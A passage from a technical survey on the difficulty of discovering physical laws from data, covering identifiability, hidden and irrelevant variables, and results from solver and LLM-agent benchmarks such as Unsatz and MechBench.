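Results on the wave systems suggest that order may matter for weaker models. Wave laws are second-order in time, while transport and reaction-diffusion laws are first-order. Four models solved all four wave systems. The other five succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts on wave systems, compared with 35 of 40 on the other two kinds. Wave laws can also include stiffness that changes with displacement, so order may not be the cause.

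The number of times a solver must differentiate its measurements is therefore more useful for a difficulty scale than the order of the law as written. For a pendulum, this number is two if the data contain only angles and one if they also contain angular velocities. DiscoverPhysics, for example, gives agents the positions and velocities of visible particles, which removes one differentiation. The difficulty each differentiation adds depends on the noise and on how the time between readings compares with the speed of the motion. It should be small for clean data or for a solver that fits simulated paths, though such a solver must still estimate any unmeasured starting velocity.

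## Data that cannot tell two laws apart

Suppose a satellite moves on a perfectly circular orbit of radius *R* around a planet's centre. Gravity accelerates it inward by Γ/*r*², where *r* is its distance from the centre and Γ is a constant. A linear spring fixed to the centre would accelerate it inward by *kr*. Because *r* always equals *R* on this orbit, a spring with *k* = Γ/*R*³ produces the same acceleration as gravity at every moment. Both laws fit equally well, however often and precisely an observer tracks the satellite. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) uses this example to show that a law can fit the data perfectly and still describe the wrong physics.

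A second satellite at twice the distance would show which law is right. With the spring, both orbits would take the same time, but under gravity the outer one would take 2.8 times as long. A slightly uneven orbit would also help. If the distance varies from *R* by up to 1%, the accelerations predicted by the two laws differ by up to about 3%. Halving the variation in distance halves that difference, and the observer then needs about four times as many readings to be equally sure which law is right.

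### Measuring the difference between two laws

Let *f* and *g* be two candidate laws that each give a system's rate of change in any state *x*, where the state is the value of every variable at one moment. Gallo and colleagues compare the laws by their average squared difference over the *N* states in the data:

*D*(*f*, *g*) = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*xₙ*) − *g*(*xₙ*)|².

For gravity and the spring on a circular orbit, *D* is zero. If *D* is small but positive, the number of readings needed to tell the laws apart grows as σ²/*D*, where σ² is the variance of the errors in the estimated rates of change.

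A solver has to separate the true law from many rivals at once. If it builds laws as weighted sums of candidate functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, as SINDy does, the *moment matrix* can be used to measure how well the data separate these rivals. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average of φ*ᵢ*φ*ⱼ* over the states in the data. Its smallest eigenvalue is the smallest *D* that any change of coefficients can produce, if the squares of the changes add up to 1. If this eigenvalue is zero, some nonzero change of coefficients has no effect on the fit.

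Take the law *x*′ = *x* + 0.1*x*³, with *x* and *x*³ as the candidate functions. The matrix then has the average of *x*² (call it *a*) and the average of *x*⁶ (*c*) on its diagonal, and the average of *x*⁴ (*b*) in the other two places. Its smallest eigenvalue is

½[*a* + *c* − √((*a* − *c*)² + 4*b*²)].

The table compares three sets of data. The last two columns concern the rival law *x*′ = 1.1*x*. They assume independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each rate of change, and an ideal observer who should pick the wrong law at most about 2% of the time.

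| States in the data | *a* | *b* | *c* | Smallest eigenvalue | *D* | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| *x* = 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 0.018 | 0.0004 | About 390 |
| *x* = 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 2 |

At *x* = 1, the functions *x* and *x*³ are equal, so 1.1*x*, 1.1*x*³ and the true law all predict a rate of 1.1. Further readings at *x* = 1 only measure that rate more precisely. At 0.9 and 1.1 the laws differ slightly, and averaging enough readings brings the noise below the difference. More readings at the same points can therefore make up for a small eigenvalue but not a zero one. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) proves that a set of continuous functions of time has an invertible matrix of this kind (one with no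 zero eigenvalue) exactly when no function in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

The example law comes from *LLM-ACES*, where several solvers were given data from it only at low values of *x*. The cubic term is tiny there, and the solvers returned nearly linear laws.

The matrix depends on the candidate functions as well as the data. If all the data lie on the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1, the functions 1, *x*² and *y*² are linearly dependent, but *x* and *y* are not. A solver with a shorter list of candidates can therefore work with less varied data.

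### One set of equations, eight kinds of motion

Most comparisons of easy and hard data use different systems, so the equations change along with the data. Gallo and colleagues avoided this by using one system throughout, the Lorenz-84 model of the atmosphere:

*x*′ = −*y*² − *z*² − 0.25*x* + 0.25*F*
*y*′ = *xy* − 4*xz* − *y* + 1
*z*′ = 4*xy* + *xz* − *z*

They varied only the constant forcing *F*, choosing eight regimes. In one, the system settles at a *fixed point* and stops changing. In two others, it repeats a small or large loop, called a *limit cycle*. The other five are increasingly *chaotic*, meaning the system never repeats and tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. They discarded the early part of each run, before the system had settled.

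SINDy chose terms from the 20 products of *x*, *y* and *z* up to third order, including a constant, and PySR built formulas from addition, subtraction and multiplication. Because the two solvers work so differently, a pattern that appears in both sets of results probably comes from the data.

The researchers scored answers with *Soft F1*, which gives partial credit. A term with true coefficient *c* and submitted coefficient *ĉ* scores exp(−3|*c* − *ĉ*|/(|*c*| + |*ĉ*|)), which is 1 for an exact match and 0.05 for a term that is missing or spurious. Precision is the average score over the submitted terms, recall is the average over the true terms, and Soft F1 is their harmonic mean. In the equation for *y*′, submitting −2*xz* instead of −4*xz* gives a Soft F1 of 0.84, and leaving out the constant gives 0.87.

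The table shows the scores with plentiful noiseless data. For the last column, the researchers offered the solvers only terms that appear in the true equations.

| Motion | Smallest eigenvalue | SINDy | PySR | True terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | 0.25 or less | 0.25 or less | SINDy 0, PySR 0.49 |
| Small cycle | 0.00006 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.00 for both |
| Large cycle | 0.0016 | 0.99 or more | 0.99 or more | 0.98 or more |
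| Chaos (five regimes) | 0.0017–0.0050 | 0.99 or more | 0.99 or more | 0.98 or more |

Scores for the large cycle and the chaotic regimes reached 0.99 by about 2,100 readings. At the fixed point, scores stayed at or below 0.25 from 20 readings to 10,000.

Knowing the true terms wasn't enough to recover the law from data at the fixed point, because every rate of change there is zero and a law with no terms fits perfectly. Gallo and colleagues prove that if at least two candidate terms are nonzero at the fixed point, then for any law built from the candidates, a different law with as many terms or fewer fits the data equally well. Only outside knowledge that rules out all such alternatives could help.

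The small cycle was hard but not impossible. SINDy's score levelled off at 0.64 because of its settings for the threshold and for a penalty on large coefficients. With the penalty removed and the threshold adjusted, SINDy recovered the equations perfectly from about 30 noiseless readings. However, the new threshold was based on the size of the smallest true coefficient, which a scientist would not know in advance. Noise also lowered the score, even with 5,000 readings, to 0.60 when it was 2% of each variable's standard deviation and to 0.28 when it was 5%.

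Noise lowered the scores in all four regimes tested, but the regimes did not always rank in the same order. With 10% noise and rates of change estimated by simple differencing, SINDy scored 0.55 on the weakest chaos, 0.44 on the strongest and 0.30 on the large cycle. PySR partly reversed this order at 20% noise, scoring 0.25 on the strongest chaos, about the same on the small cycle, and about 0.47 on the large cycle. When the data were smoothed first, these failures appeared only at higher noise levels.

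In another test, SINDy could choose from only eight cubic terms, none of which appears in the true equations, so its Soft F1 was necessarily very low. Yet on two of the five small-cycle trajectories, its equations predicted held-out data with an *R*² of 1.00. The held-out data came from a later stretch of the same trajectory, so they covered the same small loop. Such data can't be used to distinguish the true law from a wrong one that is accurate on that loop.

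### How well the matrix predicts recovery

To check that the moment matrix explains these results, Gallo and colleagues built an indicator of expected recovery for each solver. The SINDy indicator computes which terms should survive the program's first round of fitting and thresholding. The PySR indicator measures how closely wrong terms can match the true ones on the states in the data, and whether the remaining difference is larger than the noise. They then applied both indicators, unchanged, to a five-variable Lorenz-96 model, which they had not used to build the indicators. The rank correlation between indicator and Soft F1, averaged over the experiments on data volume, noise and prior knowledge, was 0.90 for SINDy and 0.87 for PySR, compared with 0.90 and 0.82 on Lorenz-84.

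The correlation between SINDy's indicator and its score partly follows from how the indicator is computed, since without noise it reproduces the solver's first step. PySR's indicator doesn't replicate the solver's procedure, so its correlation is better evidence. But in the noise experiment, noise lowers both PySR's indicator and its score, which inflates the correlation. Controlling for the noise level reduced it from 0.81 to 0.58 on Lorenz-84 and from 0.88 to 0.82 on Lorenz-96.

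Both indicators also require the true equations, so researchers can use them to explain a failure but not to predict one when the law is unknown. The smallest eigenvalue requires only the data and a list of candidates, so it can be computed before running a solver. It separated the hard regimes of Lorenz-84 from the easy ones, but Gallo and colleagues did not test it as a predictor on its own.

The evidence comes from a few simulated systems in which the solver sees every variable. Besides the two Lorenz models, these include three smaller systems, two of which have terms that no polynomial can express. On the smaller systems, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.87 for SINDy and 0.57 to 0.75 for PySR. These figures come from a single noiseless test in which PySR often scored perfectly, leaving little variation to predict.

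### Does chaos help or hinder?

Researchers disagree about whether chaotic systems are easier or harder to discover. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, argue that discovery from a single trajectory generally requires chaos. They prove that when the law could be any continuous function, one trajectory determines it only if that trajectory passes arbitrarily close to every state in the region of interest. For analytic functions, which are smooth enough to equal their own power series, a trajectory that covers less of the region can be enough. The chaotic Lorenz system of three equations meets this weaker condition because its trajectory traces out a fractal of dimension about 2.06, just over the required 2.

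They also prove that a conserved quantity makes a law undiscoverable in this sense. For a weight on a spring, with *x*′ = *v* and *v*′ = −*x*, the sum *x*² + *v*² never changes. If it starts at 1, the law *v*′ = −*x* + (*x*² + *v*² − 1) fits the trajectory equally well, because the term in parentheses is always zero on that trajectory.

In their main experiment, Shumaylov and colleagues fitted cubic polynomials to single trajectories of a 40-variable Lorenz-96 system and tested the fits on states outside the trajectory. The fits were accurate only when the forcing was strong enough to cause chaos. However, the fitting method kept every candidate term, and the test measured prediction rather than recovery of the equations. Shumaylov and colleagues accept that a solver with a restricted or sparse set of candidate terms can succeed without chaos. In the spring example, the rival law has three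 extra terms, so a solver that penalizes longer formulas would reject it.

Chaos can also help sparse methods recover a law. In *Exact Recovery of Chaotic Systems from Highly Corrupted Data*, Tran and Ward (2016) guarantee exact recovery for some classes of chaotic system. Their proof relies on chaotic trajectories behaving statistically much like random sequences.

*Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling* (Gilpin, 2021) provides evidence that chaos hinders discovery. It tested solvers on 131 chaotic systems, and errors were larger on the more chaotic ones, most clearly for the neural solver DSR. Gilpin suggests that strongly chaotic systems have more partial formulas that fit only one region of the motion, which complicates the search. These errors also measure prediction rather than recovery of the true law.

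In *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran versions of SINDy on 70 chaotic systems, with every true term in the library. They found that the strength of chaos, the degree of nonlinearity and the description length of the equations had little effect on the errors in either direction. Most of the relationships had an *R*² below 0.25, which still allows a correlation of up to 0.5, so a moderate effect is possible. The weak link with description length makes sense because SINDy never has to construct long formulas.

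Gilpin compared different equations, as did Kaptanoglu and colleagues, so differences in how hard the formulas were could be mistaken for an effect of chaos or hide one. Nearly all their systems were chaotic, so they could compare strong chaos with weak chaos, but not chaos with regular motion.

The experiments by Gallo and colleagues avoid both problems, and their results support neither side in general. On Lorenz-84, data from the large limit cycle worked as well as chaotic data, and the strongest chaos had the lowest eigenvalue of the five chaotic regimes. On Lorenz-96, chaotic data worked much better. Both limit cycles had an eigenvalue of zero, and SINDy scored only about 0.10 on the large one, even with as many effectively independent readings as it needed to score nearly 1 on chaotic data. The eigenvalue also rose at each step as the chaos got stronger. Chaos therefore helps when regular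 motion would leave some candidates indistinguishable, but adds little otherwise. With only five chaotic regimes per system, these trends are suggestive at best.

### Difficulty depends on the data as well as the law

On Lorenz-84, changing one constant raised the score for equations of the same form from below 0.25 to above 0.99. Counting terms or operators could not predict this increase, so a difficulty rating for "the Lorenz-84 equations" is meaningless unless it also specifies the trajectory.

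Using different data from the same system can have the same effect without changing the constant. Gallo and colleagues simulated a system that settles onto a circle, where three exact ties among ten candidate functions made the law unrecoverable. They replaced half of the 600 readings with ones taken before the system settled, in runs that started at various distances from the circle. Both solvers then recovered the law exactly, much as SINDy had done with data from the early flow past a cylinder.

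In *LLM-ACES*, PySR fully recovered 2 of 63 benchmark systems from one trajectory, and 28 when a selection routine added trajectories from new starting points. Some stretches of a single trajectory are also more informative than others. In *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025), Bao and Kutz identified two systems from less than a quarter of the original measurements by keeping only the informative stretches.

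A benchmark designer knows the true law, so they can calculate *D* between it and each plausible rival on the solver's data. The noise threshold σ× already uses one such value, since its *V* is *D* between the true law and the best constant. But a constant is usually far from the true law. On the circular orbit, the satellite's acceleration keeps changing direction, so *V* is large and the task looks easy by this threshold, even though it is impossible because the spring law gives the same accelerations. A difficulty scale should therefore use *D* for the closest rival of similar or lower complexity, and rate the task as impossible when that value is zero.

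## Hidden and irrelevant variables

In most of the tests so far, the data contained every variable in the law and nothing else. Scientists can rarely count on that. Their data may omit a quantity that affects the measurements, called a *hidden variable*, or include an irrelevant variable, which isn't in the law. BACON.4 could infer a hidden quantity that stayed fixed, such as a block's mass. A quantity that changes during the experiment is harder to deal with, because hiding it changes the law relating the remaining variables.

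### What hiding a variable does to a law

The Lotka–Volterra equations describe a population of prey *x* and one of predators *y*:

*x*′ = *ax* − *bxy*
*y*′ = *dxy* − *cy*

Prey breed at rate *a* and die when they meet predators. Predators die at rate *c* and breed only if they eat. Suppose an ecologist counts only the prey, and let *u* = ln *x*. Dividing the first equation by *x* gives *u*′ = *a* − *by*, so *by* = *a* − *u*′. Differentiating once more gives *u*″ = −*by*′ = *by*(*c* − *dx*). Substituting for *by* and *x* then removes the predators altogether:

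*u*″ = (*a* − *u*′)(*c* − *d*·*e*ᵘ).

The order has risen from one to two, so a solver that works from derivatives has to differentiate its counts twice, which adds noise. Written in terms of *x*, the law is *x*″ = *x*′²/*x* + (*ax* − *x*′)(*c* − *dx*). The original equations had only polynomial terms, but this one contains the quotient *x*′²/*x*, which a library of polynomials doesn't include.

The coefficient *b* has disappeared, and no amount of prey data can determine it. Five predators with *b* = 0.1 kill prey at the same rate as fifty with *b* = 0.01. Multiplying *y* by ten doesn't change the predator equation either, so the two cases always produce identical prey counts. A single count of the predators would determine *b*, because *b* = (*a* − *u*′)/*y* at that moment. Without one, the ecologist can predict the prey population if nobody interferes, but not the effect of releasing ten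 more predators.

Each further hidden variable usually raises the order again, and in many systems the elimination leaves no short formula to find. Jiang, Andreou and Chen (2026), in *Causal Fingerprints Reveal Hidden Mechanisms in Partially-Observed Dynamical Systems*, eliminate a hidden variable in a different way. Their system has a measured variable *X* and a hidden one *Y*, both subject to random disturbances:

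*X*′ = −*aX* + *Y* + noise
*Y*′ = *cX* − *bY* + noise

Solving the second equation for *Y* and substituting it into the first gives *X*′ a new term, *c*∫*e*^(−*b*(*t*−*s*))*X*(*s*)d*s*, integrated over all past times *s*. The rate of change of *X* now depends on past values of *X*, with weights that decay exponentially at rate *b*. Past disturbances to *Y* also linger in *X*, so even the true law leaves errors that are correlated from one reading to the next. A solver that treats these errors as independent will miscalculate how well a formula fits.

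### When perfect data would not be enough

A coefficient is *structurally identifiable* if complete, noise-free data on the measured variables would determine its value. When the ecologist counts only prey, *a*, *c* and *d* are identifiable but *b* is not. Anyone who knows the law can check this before collecting data, either by eliminating the unmeasured variables from the equations or by looking for a change that leaves the measured variables unchanged, such as the tenfold rescaling of the predators.

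The definition assumes that the form of the law is known and that the system varies enough for the data to determine the coefficients. If the prey population oscillates only slightly around its equilibrium, its law is approximately that of a spring, *u*″ = −*ac*(*u* − ln(*c*/*d*)). The data then give only the product *ac* and the ratio *c*/*d*, which are not enough to recover *a*, *c* and *d* separately.

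If the law's form is unknown, hiding a variable can leave even the direction of influence undetermined. In Jiang and colleagues' system, *c* is the strength of *X*'s effect on *Y*. The table shows two versions of the system in which the noise acting on *X* has strength 1, where strength is the square of the amplitude.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Strength of the noise acting on *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
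| *X* has no effect on *Y* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| *X* affects *Y* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6.75 |

According to Jiang and colleagues' formulas, *X* has a variance of 11/12 in both versions, and its correlation with its past values decays equally fast. The two versions also have the same power spectrum, which determines every statistical property of a system of this kind once it has settled, so no recording of *X* alone, however long, can show whether *X* affects *Y*.

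An experiment can distinguish the two versions. If the experimenter raises *X* by 1 and averages over many repeats, the effect fades as *e*⁻ᵗ in the first version and as (*e*⁻ᵗ + *e*⁻²ᵗ)/2 in the second. After one unit of time, 0.37 of the effect remains in the first version and 0.25 in the second.

*Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such ties are normal when researchers infer mechanisms from large observational datasets. It adds that language models make the problem worse because they tend to collapse a large set of equally good explanations. Agents that can intervene can break these ties if they choose interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results.

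### Reconstructing hidden variables from the past

Past readings can sometimes stand in for a hidden variable. For a weight on a spring with *x*″ = −*x*, the position a time τ ago was *x*(*t* − τ) = *x* cos τ − *v* sin τ, so the velocity is

*v* = (*x* cos τ − *x*(*t* − τ))/sin τ.

Two positions therefore determine the full state. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that if a system's state moves within a bounded smooth space of dimension *m*, then 2*m* + 1 readings of one variable at equal intervals almost always determine the state. Later work extended the result to fractals, for which the number of readings must exceed twice the fractal dimension. The Lorenz system's fractal dimension is about 2.06, so five readings are enough.

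The theorem requires a deterministic system, no unrecorded outside influences, and noise-free readings. Even then it holds only "almost always", and some of the exceptions matter in practice. With the spring, a delay of half a period makes sin τ zero, so the second reading adds no information. A very short delay amplifies noise, as differencing does, because it divides the noise by a small number. In the Lorenz equations, flipping the signs of *x* and *y* together leaves *z* unchanged, so no record of *z* can reveal those signs.

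Takens's theorem also doesn't guarantee a short law. For the spring, the readings obey *x*(*t* + τ) = 2 cos τ · *x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − τ), which is as simple as the original. For most nonlinear systems, the rule that gives the next reading from earlier ones has no compact formula, so it may help with prediction but not with symbolic regression. The reconstruction also doesn't identify a hidden variable as, for example, the number of predators, so a person still has to work out what the reconstructed quantity is.

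Occasional direct measurements make the task much easier. *Knowledge-Informed Kernel State Reconstruction from Heterogeneous Partial Observations* (Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2026) introduces MAAT, a program that reconstructs the unmeasured quantities so that SINDy or PySR can then search for equations. MAAT combines rare direct readings with frequent indirect ones, as a doctor might combine tumour scans with blood tests. It can also use constraints, such as requiring that the number of people who have recovered from an epidemic never falls. On COVID-19 data, its error was about a fifteenth of the next best method's, but this measures how well the curves match and doesn't show whether SINDy then found the right equations. The user must also know which hidden quantities exist and how each measurement depends on them.

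### Tests that hide part of the state

*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) measures how recovery falls as more state variables are hidden. Its program, SymLang, uses a language model to propose formulas, rejects those that break rules about units or symmetry, and ranks the rest by description length. Baig and Gillani tested SymLang and four other solvers on 133 dynamical systems with 10% noise, hiding a random share of the variables.

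| Solver | Nothing hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymLang | 83.7% | 78.3% | 61.2% | 39.4% |
| PySR | 61.3% | 58.7% | 34.1% | 21.3% |
| DSR | 57.2% | 62.4% | 38.4% | 25.1% |
| AI Feynman | 51.8% | 51.3% | 28.6% | 17.4% |
| SINDy | 34.9% | 31.7% | 18.2% | 9.6% |

Hiding half the variables lowered the solvers' scores by 17 to 27 percentage points, while hiding a quarter lowered them very little. DSR's score improved when a quarter were hidden, probably because it could add hidden variables of its own in these tests. Many of the systems, such as Lotka–Volterra, have only two variables, so the tests that hid a quarter may not have hidden any variables in those systems.

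The high rates at 50% are hard to reconcile with the elimination example. A law counts as recovered only if the solver's formula is equivalent to the true one, but a solver that sees only prey has no column for *y*, and the law it could find has a different form. SymLang can add hidden variables, but only ones that obey *z*′ = *αz* + *β*, which can't respond to the prey and so can't represent a predator. SymLang's training data also came partly from the same collections of equations as the test systems, so it may have completed some laws from memory. The order of the columns is believable, but the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about hidden variables in unfamiliar laws.

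Difficulty also depends on which variables are missing. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to find which members of a network influence each other. The method recovers these links rather than equations. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 means ranking every true link above every false one. For particles joined by springs, the method scored 1.00 when it had all positions and velocities. It still scored 1.00 on the remaining links when 30% of the particles were missing from the data, but it scored 0.55 when the data included every particle but no velocities.

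A particle missing from the data still disturbs its neighbours, but accounting for the springs between the other particles improves the predictions. Missing velocities affect the predictions for every particle, because the method predicts each snapshot from the one 0.1 time units earlier. In that time, a particle moving at its starting speed of 0.5 travels 0.05 units, whereas the pull of a spring stretched by one unit shifts it by only 0.0005. Without the velocity, the prediction error is much larger than the effect of the spring.

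Two successive noiseless positions would have given a good estimate of the velocity, but the method doesn't use two. The results for networks of model neurons were less clear-cut. Hiding the second of each neuron's two variables lowered the score only to 0.89, because the links act through the first. Removing 10% of the neurons caused one failure in three trials.

### Unsatz: worlds with an unknown number of variables

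In Unsatz, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, the agent isn't told how many variables there are. Each of the 80 simulated worlds is a short program with one equation for each variable's rate of change or update, and one for each measured signal. In one world, the agent can measure two populations and set a feed rate. The populations also depend on two unmeasured food stores, which the agent's instructions don't mention. Each store feeds one population, and the other population uses it up.

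Experiments use up units from a fixed budget, which was 243 units in that world. The agent can run the system from chosen starting values, change an input, give one variable a push, or hold it at a set value. It can use more units for a longer run or for an *assay*, which reveals the exact value of one hidden variable at one moment. It then writes its own program, in the same language as the world's program, with up to 16 open coefficients. The same routine fits the coefficients for every agent, so agents can't differ in how well they fit curves.

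Ji and colleagues set each budget by solving the world themselves, using its true structure. They looked for the set of experiments that used the least budget while still letting the fitted true program predict well under three different draws of the noise, then gave agents 2.5 to 4 times that amount. Every budget is therefore enough for an agent that finds the structure and starts the fit from roughly the right coefficients.

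Only predictions count towards the score. The final program must forecast runs from unusual starting points, runs under interventions (including some unavailable to the agent), and runs up to ten times the standard length. In deterministic worlds, the error for each of these three groups must be within a tenth of the system's variation. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24.

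Agents rarely failed because they chose the wrong experiments. Ji and colleagues fitted the true structure to the data from each of the 490 failed attempts.

| Result of fitting the true structure | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Passes from random starting coefficients | 268 (55%) |
| Passes only when started from the true coefficients | 180 (37%) |
| Fails either way | 42 (9%) |

Exchanging data between agents gave a similar result. On worlds that GPT 6 Astra had solved, its structure passed in 193 of 210 cases when refitted to data from an agent that had failed. The failing agents' structures passed in 11 of 197 cases when refitted to GPT 6 Astra's data.

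Ji and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in finding the structure, not in the data. That is mostly right, but the test shows only that the data were good enough to fit the coefficients of the true structure. A wrong structure might have fit the data equally well, leaving the agent no way to tell which was right. For example, in one attempt by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in a world with two populations, the last revision cut the error on the purchased data by 76%, while the error on a hidden test rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest feed rate, the revised equation for the second population was *b*′ = −0.427*b* + 0.441*b*², which grows without limit once *b* exceeds 0.97. None of the runs the agent had bought at that feed rate reached that value. One more run from a higher starting value could have exposed the mistake.

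### Recording the hidden variables

Ji and colleagues also compared worlds with different numbers of hidden variables. The table covers the 36 deterministic dynamical worlds outside the network domains, where every node is measured.

| Hidden variables | Worlds | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 71% |
| One | 8 | 40% |
| Two or three | 13 | 12% |

Worlds with at least one hidden variable had a combined success rate of 23%, nearly 50 percentage points below worlds without one. Hiding the variables seems to account for only part of this gap. Ji and colleagues added a measurement of every hidden variable to 18 of these worlds, changed nothing else, and gave them to four of the agents again. The agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8. On the worlds that never had a hidden variable, the same four agents succeeded in 45 of 60.

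These agents succeeded in 11% of attempts with the variables hidden, 24% with them recorded, and 75% on the other worlds. Recording the variables closed about a fifth of the 64-point gap between the hidden-variable worlds and the others. With so few attempts, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 points, but even 25 points would be well under half of the gap.

Most of the correlation between hidden variables and failure must therefore come from something else about those worlds. One possible cause is the kind of system. Of the 15 worlds without a hidden variable, 13 involve either space or delayed feedback, the kinds on which agents did best. None of the 18 rerun worlds involves either, so they would probably have been hard even if Ji and colleagues had hidden nothing.

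The experiment may somewhat understate the effect of hiding a variable, because agents could already buy assays in the original version. They bought assays in 122 of 162 attempts on these 18 worlds, and in 76 they kept buying them until they learned exactly how many hidden variables there were. This hardly helped, since programs with the right number of hidden variables passed in 8 of 69 cases and the rest in 11 of 93, which is 12% for both. An agent that knows a variable exists, or even knows its value at a few moments, still has to find the equation it obeys.

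A difficulty scale whose weight for hidden variables came from the table above would probably still predict scores on new worlds from the same generator, where hidden variables and awkward equations occur together. Its prediction would be wrong for a pendulum with an unmeasured velocity, which has a hidden variable but a very simple law.

Measuring every variable doesn't guarantee success either. In one network with twelve measured nodes, GPT 6 Astra and DeepSeek both found all sixteen links. GPT modeled the responses as curves that level off and passed with an error of 0.094. DeepSeek modeled them as straight lines and had an error of 0.97.

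### From law to mechanism

An ecologist might recover *u*″ = (*a* − *u*′)(*c* − *d*·*e*ᵘ) exactly and still not realise that there is a predator. MechBench, a benchmark from Tsinghua University, scores finding the law and finding the mechanism behind it separately. According to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese technology-press report, it has 512 problems built from 16 real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, each altered so that a model can't recite the textbook version. The agent receives data and some scientific background, and must submit the law that relates the measured quantities and the mechanism that produces it. To check the mechanism, the benchmark uses it to calculate an internal quantity that the law alone doesn't determine. If the law were Kepler's and the mechanism Newton's gravity, this quantity could be a planet's acceleration towards the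 Sun.

The table gives results on a core set of 80 problems, with both models running in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

| Model | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Correct laws with a wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 64.29% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | 43.10% |

When the researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol the correct law, it recovered 45% of the mechanisms. This suggests that finding the law was a large part of its difficulty, but it still failed on more than half the problems. Both laws and mechanisms were harder to recover in problems with more alterations. On problems with five alterations, GPT-6-Astra recovered 50% of the laws and 12.5% of the mechanisms.

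Some of those failures could have occurred because a different mechanism produces the same data. The researchers searched for plausible rivals to each mechanism and removed the ambiguous problems. 机器之心 therefore presents the gap as a weakness of the agents. That is fair as long as the search caught most of the ambiguous problems, though it could only rule out rivals that it covered.

Unsatz has no separate score for mechanisms, but its results suggest one would be useful. Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true program, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. GPT 6 Astra compared models with one and two stores to solve the world with two food stores, and passed with an error of 0.091, but its program was wrong about which population uses up which store. Some of the 224 may be rearrangements of the true program, and Ji and colleagues deliberately accept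 any program that behaves the same way. *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, which introduces the synthetic laboratory CausaLab, also reports that agents predict the right answer after recovering the wrong mechanism, and that they stop experimenting too early.

A difficulty scale therefore has to specify what counts as recovering the law, because the same data can be enough for one target and not for another. From prey counts alone, a solver can recover the second-order equation. It can also recover the pair of equations, except for the value of *b*, which those counts cannot determine.

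### Irrelevant inputs

Extra columns seriously hurt many solvers even on noiseless data, although they don't remove any information. Matsubara and colleagues made a second version of their SRSD problems by adding one to three irrelevant columns at random positions. *MOSAIC-SR* (Zheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares more than twenty solvers on both versions. The table shows recovery rates for five of these solvers, without and with the extra columns.

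| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 60% → 20% | 30% → 5% | 4% → 0% |
| DSR | 47% → 10% | 10% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| SR4MDL | 63% → 40% | 43% → 14% | 21% → 5% |
| TPSR | 47% → 32% | 44% → 36% | 20% → 17% |
| MOSAIC-SR | 85% → 74% | 55% → 55% | 35% → 31% |

PySR's recovery on the easy laws fell surprisingly far. Even with six leaf symbols instead of three, there are only about 415,000 trees with three operators, which a fast program can work through in seconds, so the size of the search can't be the main reason for failing on laws this short. DSR's recovery on the easy set fell by 37 points, but the share of problems on which its formula fitted almost perfectly rose from 63% to 77%. DSR may have used the extra columns to build formulas that fitted the data but weren't the true law. PySR's fit got worse along with its recovery, so its problem must have been different.

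MOSAIC-SR lost the fewest points on the medium set and few on the hard one. Its neural network first proposes the shape of a formula with blanks for the variables, and a separate search then tries the measured columns in each blank. Choosing the form and the variables separately may explain these small losses, but Zheng, Kang and colleagues also made many other changes, including to how the program fits constants. MOSAIC-SR's results still show that most of the other solvers' losses were avoidable. The PySR and DSR figures come from Matsubara and colleagues' original runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

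An agent that chooses its own experiments can test whether an input is relevant by changing it, holding the others fixed and checking whether the output changes. A single comparison can miss an input that matters only in part of its range. Agents in NewtonBench don't need this test, since they are given only variables that belong to the problem. *LLM-AutoSciLab* includes 57 kinds of enzyme reaction that share one assay interface, and the agent has to find out which variables matter for the reaction it is studying.

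Unsatz has a harder kind of irrelevant variable. In nine of its domains, a world can include up to two extra signals, each of which is either mostly noise or a transformed or delayed copy of a real signal. A delayed copy is correlated with the system, so a search for correlations will keep it. The instructions include a warning that some signals may be uninformative, but 115 of the 127 final programs for worlds with extra signals still predicted at least one of them.

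Part of this may be sensible caution, since a program that leaves out a real signal fails automatically, while extra signals don't count towards the score. But each extra signal uses up some of the 16 coefficients and can distort the model. In the food-store world, DeepSeek submitted four programs with hidden variables. None of those variables represented a food store, and all of them served to reproduce an extra signal that was a slightly delayed copy of the second population.

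A difficulty scale should therefore count irrelevant columns separately from the variables in the law, and record whether they are independent of those variables or copies of them. Better solvers seem largely able to handle independent columns. A copy can fit passive data as well as the variable it duplicates, and then only an intervention will show which one belongs in the law.

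## Prior knowledge of the law

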